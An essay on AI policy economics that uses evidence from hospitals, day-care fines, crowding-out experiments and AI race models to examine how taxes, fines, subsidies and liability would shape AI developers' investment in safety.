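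As Chirat explains, Baumol used this to account for companies passing higher overheads on to their customers. A company already charging the most profitable price would gain nothing by raising it, but one that has kept prices low to boost sales can raise them to make more profit, though it will sell less. An AI company that mainly wants as many users as possible might likewise respond to a flat levy by charging more and serving fewer people, without slowing its research.

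The effect of a tax on each unit sold is less predictable. Li and Yao (2007), in *Sales Maximization and Profit Maximization*, correct a common textbook mistake about how the two kinds of firm respond to such a tax. The sales-maximizer does not always cut output by more. If the owners in the example insisted on a profit of only 5, a tax of 1 per unit would not change the sales-maximizer's output, because it would still earn 7 by selling 5 units. The profit-maximizer would cut its output from 4 units to 3.5. A company whose owners demand little profit can absorb a tax without cutting output, much as a founder with outside money can.

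Galbraith objected that Baumol assumed firms care about sales when they set prices but about profit when they choose investments. Baumol conceded that firms differ in how they compromise between sales and profit. In *On the Theory of Oligopoly*, a 1972 reprint of the original paper, he describes the model as fitting his "own rather spotty observation" of some American firms.

### What hospitals do with gains and losses

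Hospitals provide better evidence, because companies, charities and governments run them side by side. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, studied 397 Californian hospitals as the state changed how it paid for the care of the poor. From 1990, California gave extra money to hospitals where at least 25% of costs went on patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Qualifying hospitals received an extra $240 to $1,052 for each day they treated a Medicaid patient.

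The scheme had a price effect because it made Medicaid patients more profitable. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million in the following year by attracting a few more poor patients. The scheme also had a budget effect because hospitals that already treated many poor people received a windfall. In the first year, the payments equaled about 45% of the qualifying hospitals' previous revenue.

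Duggan measured the price effect by comparing hospitals above or fairly near the threshold with hospitals far below it, before and after the change, while adjusting for a simultaneous expansion of Medicaid. For-profit hospitals with a strong incentive each took in roughly 540 more Medicaid patients a year. Nonprofits responded at least as strongly, and the small difference between the two could be due to chance. Neither group took in more uninsured patients, whom the scheme gave them little extra reason to treat. If nonprofit hospitals are any guide, a charitable purpose in a company's charter won't stop it from responding to prices.

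The windfall is a closer test of what the managers wanted. We would expect managers who cared more about poor patients than about money to spend it on those patients. For every $100 received, nonprofit hospitals' net worth rose by about $85 and for-profit hospitals' by about $100, a difference that could again be chance. Almost all of the increase was in financial assets, with no detectable increase in running costs or in buildings and equipment. The nonprofits behaved like the profit-seeker in the race model who keeps a refund. Hospitals aren't racing to be first, though, and Duggan notes that nonprofit hospitals rely less on donations and volunteers than most nonprofits do, so founders with a strong sense of mission might behave differently.

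Losses had a different effect. In *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks*, Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2017) treated hospitals' losses in the 2008 stock market crash as something close to a flat charge. Nonprofit hospitals held $244 billion in assets before the crash, and some lost far more than others because of how they had invested. The losses seemed unrelated to local demand for medical care. A profit-maximizing hospital should absorb such a loss without changing its prices or services, since it had already chosen the most profitable ones, but a hospital that had been giving up some profit for its patients should give up less.

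The nonprofits cut back selectively. On average, those with larger losses dropped more of their unprofitable services, such as trauma care, emergency psychiatric care, and drug and alcohol treatment, but kept their profitable ones. Their spending per patient and their care for people who couldn't pay stayed about the same. The average hospital didn't raise its prices. Only the most prestigious hospitals, less than a tenth of the total, seem to have done so, and the evidence for that is statistically weak. Dranove and colleagues call their findings mixed, and they had no comparable group of for-profit hospitals to confirm that for-profits would have absorbed the loss.

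A flat levy on AI developers may reduce the safety research they do out of conviction. Like a psychiatric emergency room, this research costs more than it brings in, so a laboratory short of money may cut it first. The laboratory may also protect whatever outsiders watch most closely. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals were reluctant to cut free care partly because people often judge them by it.

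Two other studies suggest that fixed costs make nonprofits behave more like businesses. Chang and Jacobson, cited by Dranove and colleagues, found that nonprofit hospitals expanded their more profitable services when California required hospitals to strengthen their buildings against earthquakes. Dalton and Warren (2016) found that nonprofit hospitals in California contract out fewer services than for-profit ones, which they attribute to a wish to keep control. The difference shrinks when a fixed cost makes each dollar saved more valuable. Similarly, a rising entry fee in the race model pushes the win-seeker's investment down toward the profit-seeker's.

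Even for-profit hospitals may respond to changes in their budgets. Liew and Murphy (2024) found that the 2017 US tax cuts, which left for-profit hospitals with more cash relative to nonprofits, led the for-profits to invest more, mainly in capital assets. But lower taxes on profits also make investment more rewarding, so the result combines that incentive with the effect of having more cash. Companies that can't borrow freely have to invest out of the cash they have, whatever their owners want.

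Of the hospitals in this evidence, government hospitals most resemble a developer with outside money. Before the Californian scheme, the public hospitals that later qualified for it got about 30% of their revenue from county subsidies. Duggan found that for every $100 these hospitals received from the scheme, their counties cut the subsidy by about $100, so the hospitals were no richer. They did not compete for the newly profitable patients, and their share of the state's Medicaid patients fell from 42% to 29% between 1990 and 1995.

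Economists call this a soft budget constraint. The term usually describes an owner who covers losses, whereas the counties took away gains, but in both cases the owner offsets the policy's effect on the budget. If a state or a rich parent company makes up whatever a tax takes from its AI laboratory, the laboratory's budget won't change, and the tax will work only if the owner minds paying it. Owners don't always offset the whole amount. In a later study of the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of the Affordable Care Act* (2019), Duggan, Gupta and Jackson found that a substantial share of the federal money only replaced local funding in California, but hospitals' revenue and profits still rose, and government hospitals gained the most.

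## Do fines and payments weaken motives people already have?

In the race model, a developer's motives are fixed. A tax there changes what a founder can afford and what the spending brings in, but not how much the founder wants glory. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that money can change people's motives. If so, a penalty for carelessness could make some people more careless.

Suppose testing a model costs $8 million and no law requires it. A founder who would pay up to $10 million to avoid endangering strangers runs the tests. The government then introduces a fine for untested releases that costs an offender $3 million on average. If the founder still cares as much about endangering strangers, they would now pay up to $13 million for testing. But if they come to feel that paying the fine settles the matter, they would pay only up to $3 million, so they skip the tests. A fine that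 cost more than $8 million on average would get the model tested in either case, so in this example only a smaller fine could backfire.

### A fine read as a price

The best-known evidence comes from day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind if parents came after the four o'clock pickup time. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals at ten private centers over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centers dropped the fine without explanation.

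| Average late arrivals per center per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine at six centers) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centers for about three or four weeks, then leveled off. Each center had about 34 children, so the share of late pick-ups rose from roughly 5% to 10%, then to 11% after the fine ended.

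One explanation is that the fine removed parents' guilt. They had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't exploit. The fine turned it into a service with a price, and that price was only what a babysitter earned in 30 to 40 minutes. This explains the increase, but not why the guilt apparently didn't return in week 17, when the extra care became free again. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add that once people start to see something as a commodity, they keep seeing it that way.

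Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation, which doesn't involve guilt, is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents could only guess what the manager would do if they came late too often, such as expelling their child. A small fine suggested that the manager had nothing worse in mind. Parents tested this over a few weeks, found that nothing else happened, and remembered this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

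The difference matters a lot for AI because a fine can replace a developer's conscience only if the developer had one, while even a completely selfish developer would learn from a small fine how light the penalty is. AI companies currently face threats that are hard to predict, such as untested lawsuits and sudden government orders like the one that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. If a legislature replaced all of these threats with a modest schedule of fines, developers would learn that they had little to fear.

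A French town got the opposite result from Haifa's. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining parents who came late to its 32 after-school centers. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. They credit three features of the scheme that were missing in Haifa:

- The town consulted parents before introducing it.
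- It justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, rather than by the cost.
- The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

The threat of exclusion fits the idea that parents in Haifa had learned they faced nothing worse than a fine, since parents in Asnières could draw no such conclusion. But the town changed everything at once and at all its centers, so the figures can't show which feature mattered, or how much lateness would have fallen anyway. Lateness was also much rarer there to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups. (In online surveys describing a similar day-care center, people also said that a fine would make them late less often, though what people say in a survey may not be what they do at four in the afternoon.)

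A clear statement that something is wrong may protect people's moral motives. *Social preferences and public economics* (Bowles and Hwang, 2008) describes experiments by Galbiati and Vertova in which the organizers told people how much they ought to contribute to a common fund. People's contributions changed when the stated obligation changed, even though the financial reward for each extra unit stayed the same.

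If companies react in a similar way, negligence rules may weaken conscience less than strict liability does. A court that finds a developer negligent says the developer did wrong. Under strict liability, careful and careless developers both pay for the harm they cause, so the payment looks more like a price. That price is high, though, and even a founder who no longer felt any moral obligation would test to avoid it if delay had no drawbacks and the company could pay.

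### Losing the sense of having chosen

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed a different mechanism, based on enjoyment rather than guilt. People enjoy an activity partly because they feel they have chosen it. When someone starts paying them, they begin to see the payment as their reason for doing it. The activity then feels controlled by someone else, and they enjoy it less. If the payment stops, they have less reason to continue than they did before it started.

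Threats and close supervision should have a similar effect, because they also make people feel controlled. Praise should have the opposite effect, as long as it tells people they are good at something without pushing them to do it.

In a typical experiment, researchers give people some puzzles and pay half of them. Then they leave everyone alone with the puzzles and a few other things to do, and measure how long each person carries on with the puzzles for no money. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies of how rewards affect motivation. They measured the effects in standard deviations:

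| What people received | Change in what they freely chose to do | Change in the interest they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for doing the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Payment for finishing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Payment for doing it well | −0.28 | No significant drop reported |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

A drop of 0.40 means the average person who had been paid was less drawn to the task than about 66% of those who hadn't. This effect is noticeable but moderate, and the drop in reported interest is less than half as large. Material rewards tended to harm children's motivation more than college students'.

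The free-choice measure shows what people do after payment ends. Salaried researchers and laboratories that are taxed every year are in a different position because the payments continue. A subsidy that the next government might abolish is more like the experiments. If laboratories had come to think of safety work as something the state pays for, they might do less of it after the subsidy ended than they did before it began.

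### Good deeds that stop proving anything

People may also do good because they want others to think well of them, and payment makes it harder for others to tell why they did it. Bénabou and Tirole use this idea to model when a payment will backfire.

Each person chooses how much good to do, *a*, which takes *ka²/2* in effort. People differ in how much they care about the cause (*vₐ*) and about money (*vᵧ*), and they receive a payment of *y* for each unit of good. Other people see what they do and what they are paid, but not their motives.

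Without a payment, someone who does more must care more about the cause, so onlookers can work out *vₐ* exactly. With a payment, effort depends on *vₐ + yvᵧ*, and a large effort could come from a generous person or a greedy one. Onlookers therefore credit only part of any extra effort to generosity. If generosity and greed are unrelated, that part is

*ρ(y) = 1/(1 + θ²y²)*,

where *θ* measures how much people vary in their desire for money compared with how much they vary in their concern for the cause. With no payment *ρ* is 1, and it falls toward zero as the payment rises.

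A person who takes all this into account will choose

*a = (vₐ + yvᵧ)/k + μρ(y)*,

where *μ* is how much they want to seem good. (The full model subtracts another term for people who also mind seeming greedy.) A higher payment raises the first part of the formula and lowers the second.

Suppose *vₐ* and *μ* are both 4, and *k*, *vᵧ* and *θ* are all 1.

| Payment | Good done out of concern | Good done for money | Good done for reputation | Total |
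|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

Any payment between about 0.3 and 3.7 does worse than no payment. People in this example still care about the cause, but they have lost a way to prove that they do. A fine for failing to do good has the same effect, because in the model it is equivalent to a payment for doing good.

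Bénabou and Tirole find support in an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could pass the money on to a cancer charity. Among men the figures were 28%, 37% and 33%, and the rise from 28% to 37% could be chance. The model can explain the difference between women and men if women care more about seeming compassionate. All of these percentages are imprecise, because the 238 people were split into six groups by sex and offer.

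For AI developers, the size of *θ* depends on how unsure outsiders are about their desire for money. Outsiders still disagree about whether OpenAI's founders wanted wealth or a better world. If OpenAI took a large subsidy for safety work, outsiders could learn even less about the company's motives from that work. The same subsidy would do less damage to the reputations of founders known to have given away nearly all their money.

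Penalties can also make reputation a stronger motive. Suppose nearly all laboratories run a certain test, and a fine persuades most of the rest to run it too. Skipping the test then becomes more shameful, because only a small and disreputable group still does it. Bénabou and Tirole expect this effect for behavior resembling crime, which most people avoid anyway. A fine for falling below a standard that nearly everyone meets may therefore work better than its size suggests. They expect the reverse for rare sacrifices, because a payment attracts more ordinary people and makes the sacrifice less of an honor. Rewards for exceptional virtue may therefore be less effective than their size suggests.

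### How much work money buys

A drop in interest matters to a regulator mainly if it makes people's work worse. Cerasoli and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, combined results from 183 samples, covering 212,468 people in schools, workplaces and physical activities. People who were more interested in a task performed better, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.45, whether or not they were also rewarded. Interest predicted performance less strongly when the reward depended directly on performance, as crowding-out theory predicts.

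Interest predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Paying for each safety test might therefore produce many tests but few discoveries. The correlations don't prove that interest causes good work, since people also tend to enjoy what they are good at.

Economists have found little effect of financial incentives on performance of any kind. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics journals. The average correlation between incentives and performance was only 0.046, and even that is probably too high. Economists expect incentives to work, and statistically significant positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. After correcting for this, Cala and colleagues put the average at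 about 0.02. Only laboratory experiments showed a slightly larger effect, about 0.07.

Crowding out is only one possible explanation for a total effect close to zero. Money may motivate people but weaken their other motives by the same amount. Alternatively, people may not care much about small payments, or thinking about the reward may distract them from the task.

A better test is to compare enjoyable tasks with dull ones, which offer little enjoyment for payment to crowd out. Crowding-out theory predicts that incentives will work less well on the enjoyable ones, but the average correlation was 0.069 for enjoyable tasks and 0.025 for dull ones. When Cala and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the experiments, this gap almost disappeared under one method and reversed under another. So the economics experiments don't clearly support crowding out, and they offer even less support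 for the belief that higher pay reliably improves performance.

The two groups of experiments could both be roughly right, because Deci and colleagues looked at motivation, often after the payments had ended, while Cala and colleagues looked at performance. But the figures from psychology may be inflated. Cala and colleagues point out that none of the psychologists' meta-analyses on this subject corrected for publication bias.

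I̶t would be a mistake to conclude from these averages that companies ignore money.

Only 147 of the 1,568 estimates concern performance at work, and the rest come mostly from school grades, games and charitable acts. The Californian hospitals took in hundreds more Medicaid patients a year when the state made those patients profitable. AI companies, like hospitals, have managers whose job is to notice changes in what is profitable.

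### Payments for conservation and other public goods

Governments and charities often pay people to protect forests or other shared resources, something many of them already did to some extent without pay. Field studies of these payments disagree. *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (Lancker, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) cites one that found crowding out, several that found mixed results or no effect, and one that found crowding in. It also cites Vorlaufer and colleagues, who found no effect on behavior six years after an incentive scheme ended. That is more reassuring than the result in Haifa, where parents were still coming late four weeks after the fine ended.

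Lancker and colleagues gave 2,058 people in rural Senegal real money and let them donate some of it, once with a private reward for donating and once without, in random order. The reward grew with the donation up to a threshold and then stopped growing.

Someone who gives more than the threshold when there is no reward should give at least as much when there is one, provided the reward doesn't affect their pleasure in giving. The reward doesn't change the price of giving above the threshold, because that part of the gift earns nothing in either game. If anything, the reward leaves the person with more money to give.

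These people gave 13% less on average. The fall was larger among the most generous, and among people with more wealth and education. Chance might explain some of the fall, since people who happened to give an unusually large amount in one game would tend to give less in the other. But chance alone shouldn't have made the order of the games matter, and the fall was much clearer when the rewarded game came second. People seem to react worse when someone starts paying them for what they already did for free.

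A tax credit for the first few million dollars of safety testing would be structured like this reward. Laboratories that already spend more than the credit covers would have no financial reason to change, but they might start treating the credit's limit as the amount society expects of them. People in Senegal dividing up an experimenter's money are in a very different position from a company's board, so the 13% isn't a forecast. The experiment does show that the laboratories to watch are the ones that were doing the most testing before the credit existed.

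### Which motive would money displace in an AI laboratory?

Underhill (2019) points out in *Money That Costs Too Much* that crowding out can benefit society when an incentive displaces a harmful motive, such as racial bias. In an AI laboratory, the effect on safety depends on which motive the policy weakens: conscience, interest in safety research, or curiosity about what more capable systems can do.

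Conscience would be the worst motive to lose, and the Haifa parents are the nearest comparison. But they paid the fine themselves, while an AI company would pay for its staff. An engineer who would have objected to a rushed release might decide that the risk is now a matter for the lawyers. Or the fine might help the engineer, who could tell an indifferent manager that skipping the tests will cost $20 million. None of these experiments tested which reaction is more common.

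Interest in safety research is closer to the kind of motivation Deci and Ryan studied. Payment is most likely to weaken it if a laboratory pays for each result, since this makes people feel most controlled. Tiny payments may be especially harmful. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini gave people 60 shekels for taking part and asked them 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. However, safety researchers at the big companies already earn high salaries, so a new payment wouldn't turn unpaid work into paid work. A safety grant that buys them computers also needn't make them feel controlled.

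If a policy weakened researchers' curiosity about capabilities, it would probably make AI safer, because they would be less eager to build the next system. Deci and Ryan's account implies that the policy most likely to do this is paying them more for capabilities research. AI companies already pay these researchers very well, and it doesn't seem to have put many of them off. High pay also attracts new researchers and keeps others from leaving, which could easily outweigh any loss of enjoyment.

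Most of the experiments pay people to do something they enjoy, whereas a tax on computing power would make research more expensive. Researchers might resent the tax as an attempt to control them and enjoy their work less. Or they might enjoy it as much as ever but resent the government, which is one way rules for AI researchers could backfire, as Baum has warned. Researchers who carry on despite the tax would also have more evidence that they aren't doing it for the money. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who give up money to do something look less greedy, so a tax could even make the research more prestigious.

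The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that taxing capabilities research would make researchers less curious. If such a tax slows the research, it will be because laboratories can afford fewer or smaller experiments, or no longer find them worth the cost.

### Why crowding out can justify a larger incentive

Bowles and Hwang show that governments should sometimes, but not always, use financial incentives less when these crowd out better motives. In their model, each dollar of subsidy changes the value that people place on doing the right thing by *λ* dollars. If *λ* is zero, there is no crowding out. If it is −0.5, each dollar of subsidy reduces that value by 50 cents, so the subsidy is only half as effective as it would be without crowding out.

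Suppose the government wants a founder to run a test that costs $8 million, and the founder's conscience is worth $6 million. The gap is $2 million. More generally, the subsidy has to be

*s = (cost − conscience)/(1 + λ)*.

Without crowding out, a subsidy of $2 million is enough. If *λ* is −0.5, that subsidy reduces the value of the founder's conscience to $5 million, and the two together fall $1 million short of the cost. The government has to pay $4 million, which leaves conscience worth $4 million and just covers the cost. If *λ* is −0.75, the government has to pay the full $8 million, because a subsidy that large reduces the value of conscience to zero. A government with a fixed target should therefore respond to moderate crowding out by paying more.

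If *λ* is −1 or lower, each dollar of subsidy removes at least a dollar's worth of conscience, and Bowles and Hwang conclude that the government should offer nothing. Their conclusion assumes that a large enough subsidy can make people dislike doing the right thing. If conscience cannot fall below zero, a subsidy of $8 million would still work, and the government's real choice would be between paying the whole cost and paying nothing.

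If a government has no fixed target and wants the greatest net benefit to society, crowding out affects how much it should spend in two opposite ways. It makes each dollar of subsidy less effective, which is a reason to spend less. But it also means people contribute less, and that is a reason to spend more if the first few contributions are the most valuable, because each one the subsidy produces is then worth more.

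In a simulation by Bowles and Hwang, the best subsidy is 0.67 without crowding out. It rises to 0.77 when *λ*, which measures crowding out, is about −0.9, and then drops to zero as *λ* reaches −1. Even with the subsidy at 0.77, contributions are only 0.024, compared with 0.215 without crowding out. The best subsidy can rise in this simulation because early contributions are worth more than later ones. When every contribution is equally valuable, crowding out always makes the best subsidy smaller. Safety testing is probably more like the simulation, because the first tests of a new model should find the most obvious dangers.

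Bowles and Hwang don't model fines, but they note that fines crowd out good motives too, usually to a different degree. If a fine weakens conscience in a similar way, a government worried about the $3 million fine for untested releases could reasonably either drop the fine and rely on the founder's conscience, or raise the fine above $8 million and stop relying on conscience.

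## Does a winner-take-all race cancel the effect of penalties?

A founder who would lose a race by stopping to test may prefer to pay a fine. Most economic models of such races leave out fines, but they still show the incentives a fine has to overcome. A race can cancel the deterrent effect of a disaster that would hurt every developer alike, but it only weakens the effect of a penalty that falls on one developer.

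### How much safety the leader can afford

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of a race to build powerful AI, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, whereas teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model choose only how much to spend. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster. A disaster destroys everything that any team values.

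The model's measure of rivalry is "enmity", or *e*. If a team values its own safe victory at 1, it values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the result is safe, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it takes too much care, the follower can win by taking less. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under *s − Δ*, so overtaking is worth about *s − Δ* to it, while accepting defeat is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore accepts defeat only if *s* is at most *Δ/e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken.

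With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be perfectly safe. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 1, the chance rises to 80%.

Credit for being first creates enmity. If both founders value a safe AI at 4, whoever builds it, and being first at another 4, then a win is worth 8 and a rival's win is worth 4, so enmity is 0.5. Founders with a strong mission would put more weight on the safe AI and have less enmity. Founders who wanted only the credit would have an enmity of 1, even if they had no ill will toward each other.

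A tax reduces enmity only by shrinking the monetary part of the prize. If being first brings only profit, a 50% tax lowers enmity from 1/2 to 1/3 and the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%. If being first brings equal amounts of profit and credit, the same tax lowers enmity only to 3/7 and the chance of disaster only to 53%.

The original model excludes damages because nobody survives a disaster to collect them. But suppose a disaster wiped out the gains from AI while the courts kept working, and the team that caused it had to pay damages of 1. The leader could then choose a safety level of 0.56 instead of 0.4, because overtaking it by cutting corners would be less attractive. The result is the same whether the prize is money or credit, provided founders would trade one for the other. Damages of a quarter of the prize would still make this race noticeably safer.

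### Why a shared disaster may deter nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why founders might not be careful even though a catastrophe would ruin them too, whether or not they owed damages. If a catastrophe would hurt every developer equally, whoever caused it, each developer faces the same loss whether it deploys first or a rival does, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision about when to deploy. For example, a founder who expects a rival to deploy an equally dangerous system next month can't escape the danger by waiting, which would change only who gets the prize.

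Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster caused by the others, so it may as well try to win.

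For example, suppose four equally matched firms race for a prize of 10, with a 30% chance of a disaster that would cost each firm 30. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 2, because its expected prize is 7 and its expected loss from a disaster is 9. But if one firm withdraws, the other three carry on and the risk falls only to 28%. That firm would expect to lose 8.4 by withdrawing and 7.25 by racing, so it races.

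But racing is better by only 1.15, so a charge of 1.2 for taking part would persuade this firm to withdraw, although the prospect of losing 30 in a disaster does not. If the founder also valued the credit for a safe victory at 10, the charge would have to exceed 2.9. If the founder would keep that credit even after a disaster, it would have to exceed 3.65. Prestige makes the necessary charge two or three times as large in this example, but the charge still works because the firm can avoid it by withdrawing.

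Charges also leave firms with less money, which can make AI more or less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a small market, it also makes AGI less dangerous when it arrives, because firms spend some of the money on safety, but in a large market it makes AGI more dangerous. A levy on a few big laboratories could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

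The model could also explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation but keep building. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita thinks firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors. An executive could want regulation for this reason without being especially public-spirited.

### When rivals can see each other slow down

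The cancellation argument depends on the assumption that rivals will continue regardless of what one developer does. If a rival would stop after seeing that developer stop, stopping does reduce the danger.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that watch each other and can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm could do better by changing its plans). If the risk is intermediate, the firms might race or hold back. If it is high, holding back is the only equilibrium. So in this model, a more dangerous technology makes firms more careful.

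Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats gains a bigger lead the longer a rival takes to find out. Restraint is easier to sustain if safety research progresses quickly, or if firms care about harm to society as well as their own losses.

These firms earn profits continuously, and their race has no fixed end. A firm that pauses alongside its rival keeps earning, and one that falls behind can catch up. But nobody can win back the credit for building the first AGI. Once a founder has it, a rival's threat to start racing again comes too late to deter them. Developers would therefore probably find it harder to restrain a race for credit than a race for profit.

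Human extinction would destroy prestige as thoroughly as profit, so if that were the likely disaster, a high risk should deter founders motivated by either. A smaller disaster might ruin a company and still leave its founder famous for having been first. It might also make the founder infamous. Infamy would fall mainly on the person responsible, so unlike a shared catastrophe, it wouldn't cancel out.

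Rivals' beliefs about each other's motives can matter as much as the motives themselves. In another model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms would rather stop together. The same can happen when news travels slowly, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms might stop immediately or race until disaster.

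A founder with a reputation for wanting glory regardless of the consequences could therefore keep a cautious rival racing, even if the reputation were false. Even Altman's co-founders were unsure of his motives in 2017, and competitors presumably know less. A penalty that everyone believed was large enough to deter any developer would help, because rivals would no longer need to trust each other's motives.

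Some leaders of AI companies describe their position similarly. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get.

### How much of the danger comes from the race?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much the race adds to the danger. The model has three identical laboratories and covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, spends 5% on safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A catastrophe at any laboratory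 wipes out all three.

Arriving early helps a laboratory win a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A laboratory with a one-year lead over two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

The laboratories go faster than they would if they chose their speeds jointly, because they are competing for the prize and because each bears only a third of the harm that its own speed adds. The rest of that harm is an externality like those that liability is meant to correct, except that the victims here are the other laboratories.

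Gan combines the two forces in a "hurdle", which is how much one more month of delay has to reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. If the three set a common pace, the hurdle is just their discount rate *r*, which is 0.25% a month. For a racing laboratory it is

*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With *N* = 3, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, or 33 times as high as under a common pace.

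| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the harm its own speed adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the danger depends on the order in which Gan removes two forces, the contest itself and each laboratory's disregard for some of the harm it adds. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the harm it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other.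 A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm it adds will take three times as much risk for the same prize.

Gan doesn't discuss liability, but the second row of the table shows what it could achieve. If each laboratory had to compensate the others in full for the danger it added, it would take all of that harm into account, and the risk would fall from 75% to 33% even with the contest unchanged. In practice, a laboratory that had caused a catastrophe couldn't pay anyone, so the state would have to rely on a tax or compulsory insurance.

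A tax on the prize would also slow the race, but by less if part of the prize is prestige. By Gan's figures, taking two thirds of a purely commercial prize would cut the risk from 75% to 49%. If half the prize were prestige, taking two thirds of the money would cut it only to about 65%. Even taking all the money would leave it between 53% and 66%.

These numbers illustrate how the forces interact and are not a forecast. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, so the contest accounts for whatever part of that half the other forces don't. If the full-speed risk is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and removing it second closes 20%.

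If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, the laboratories in Gan's model would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a contest. In surveys, the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, though Gan points out that the risk during an all-out race should be higher than the risk in general. Anyone who thinks the danger is small should still attribute less of it to the race.

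### One laboratory's restraint and a common rule

A laboratory that slows down alone improves its rivals' chances of winning. When one of the three laboratories in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level under a common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

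| Limit on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one laboratory obeys | Chance of catastrophe if all three obey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |

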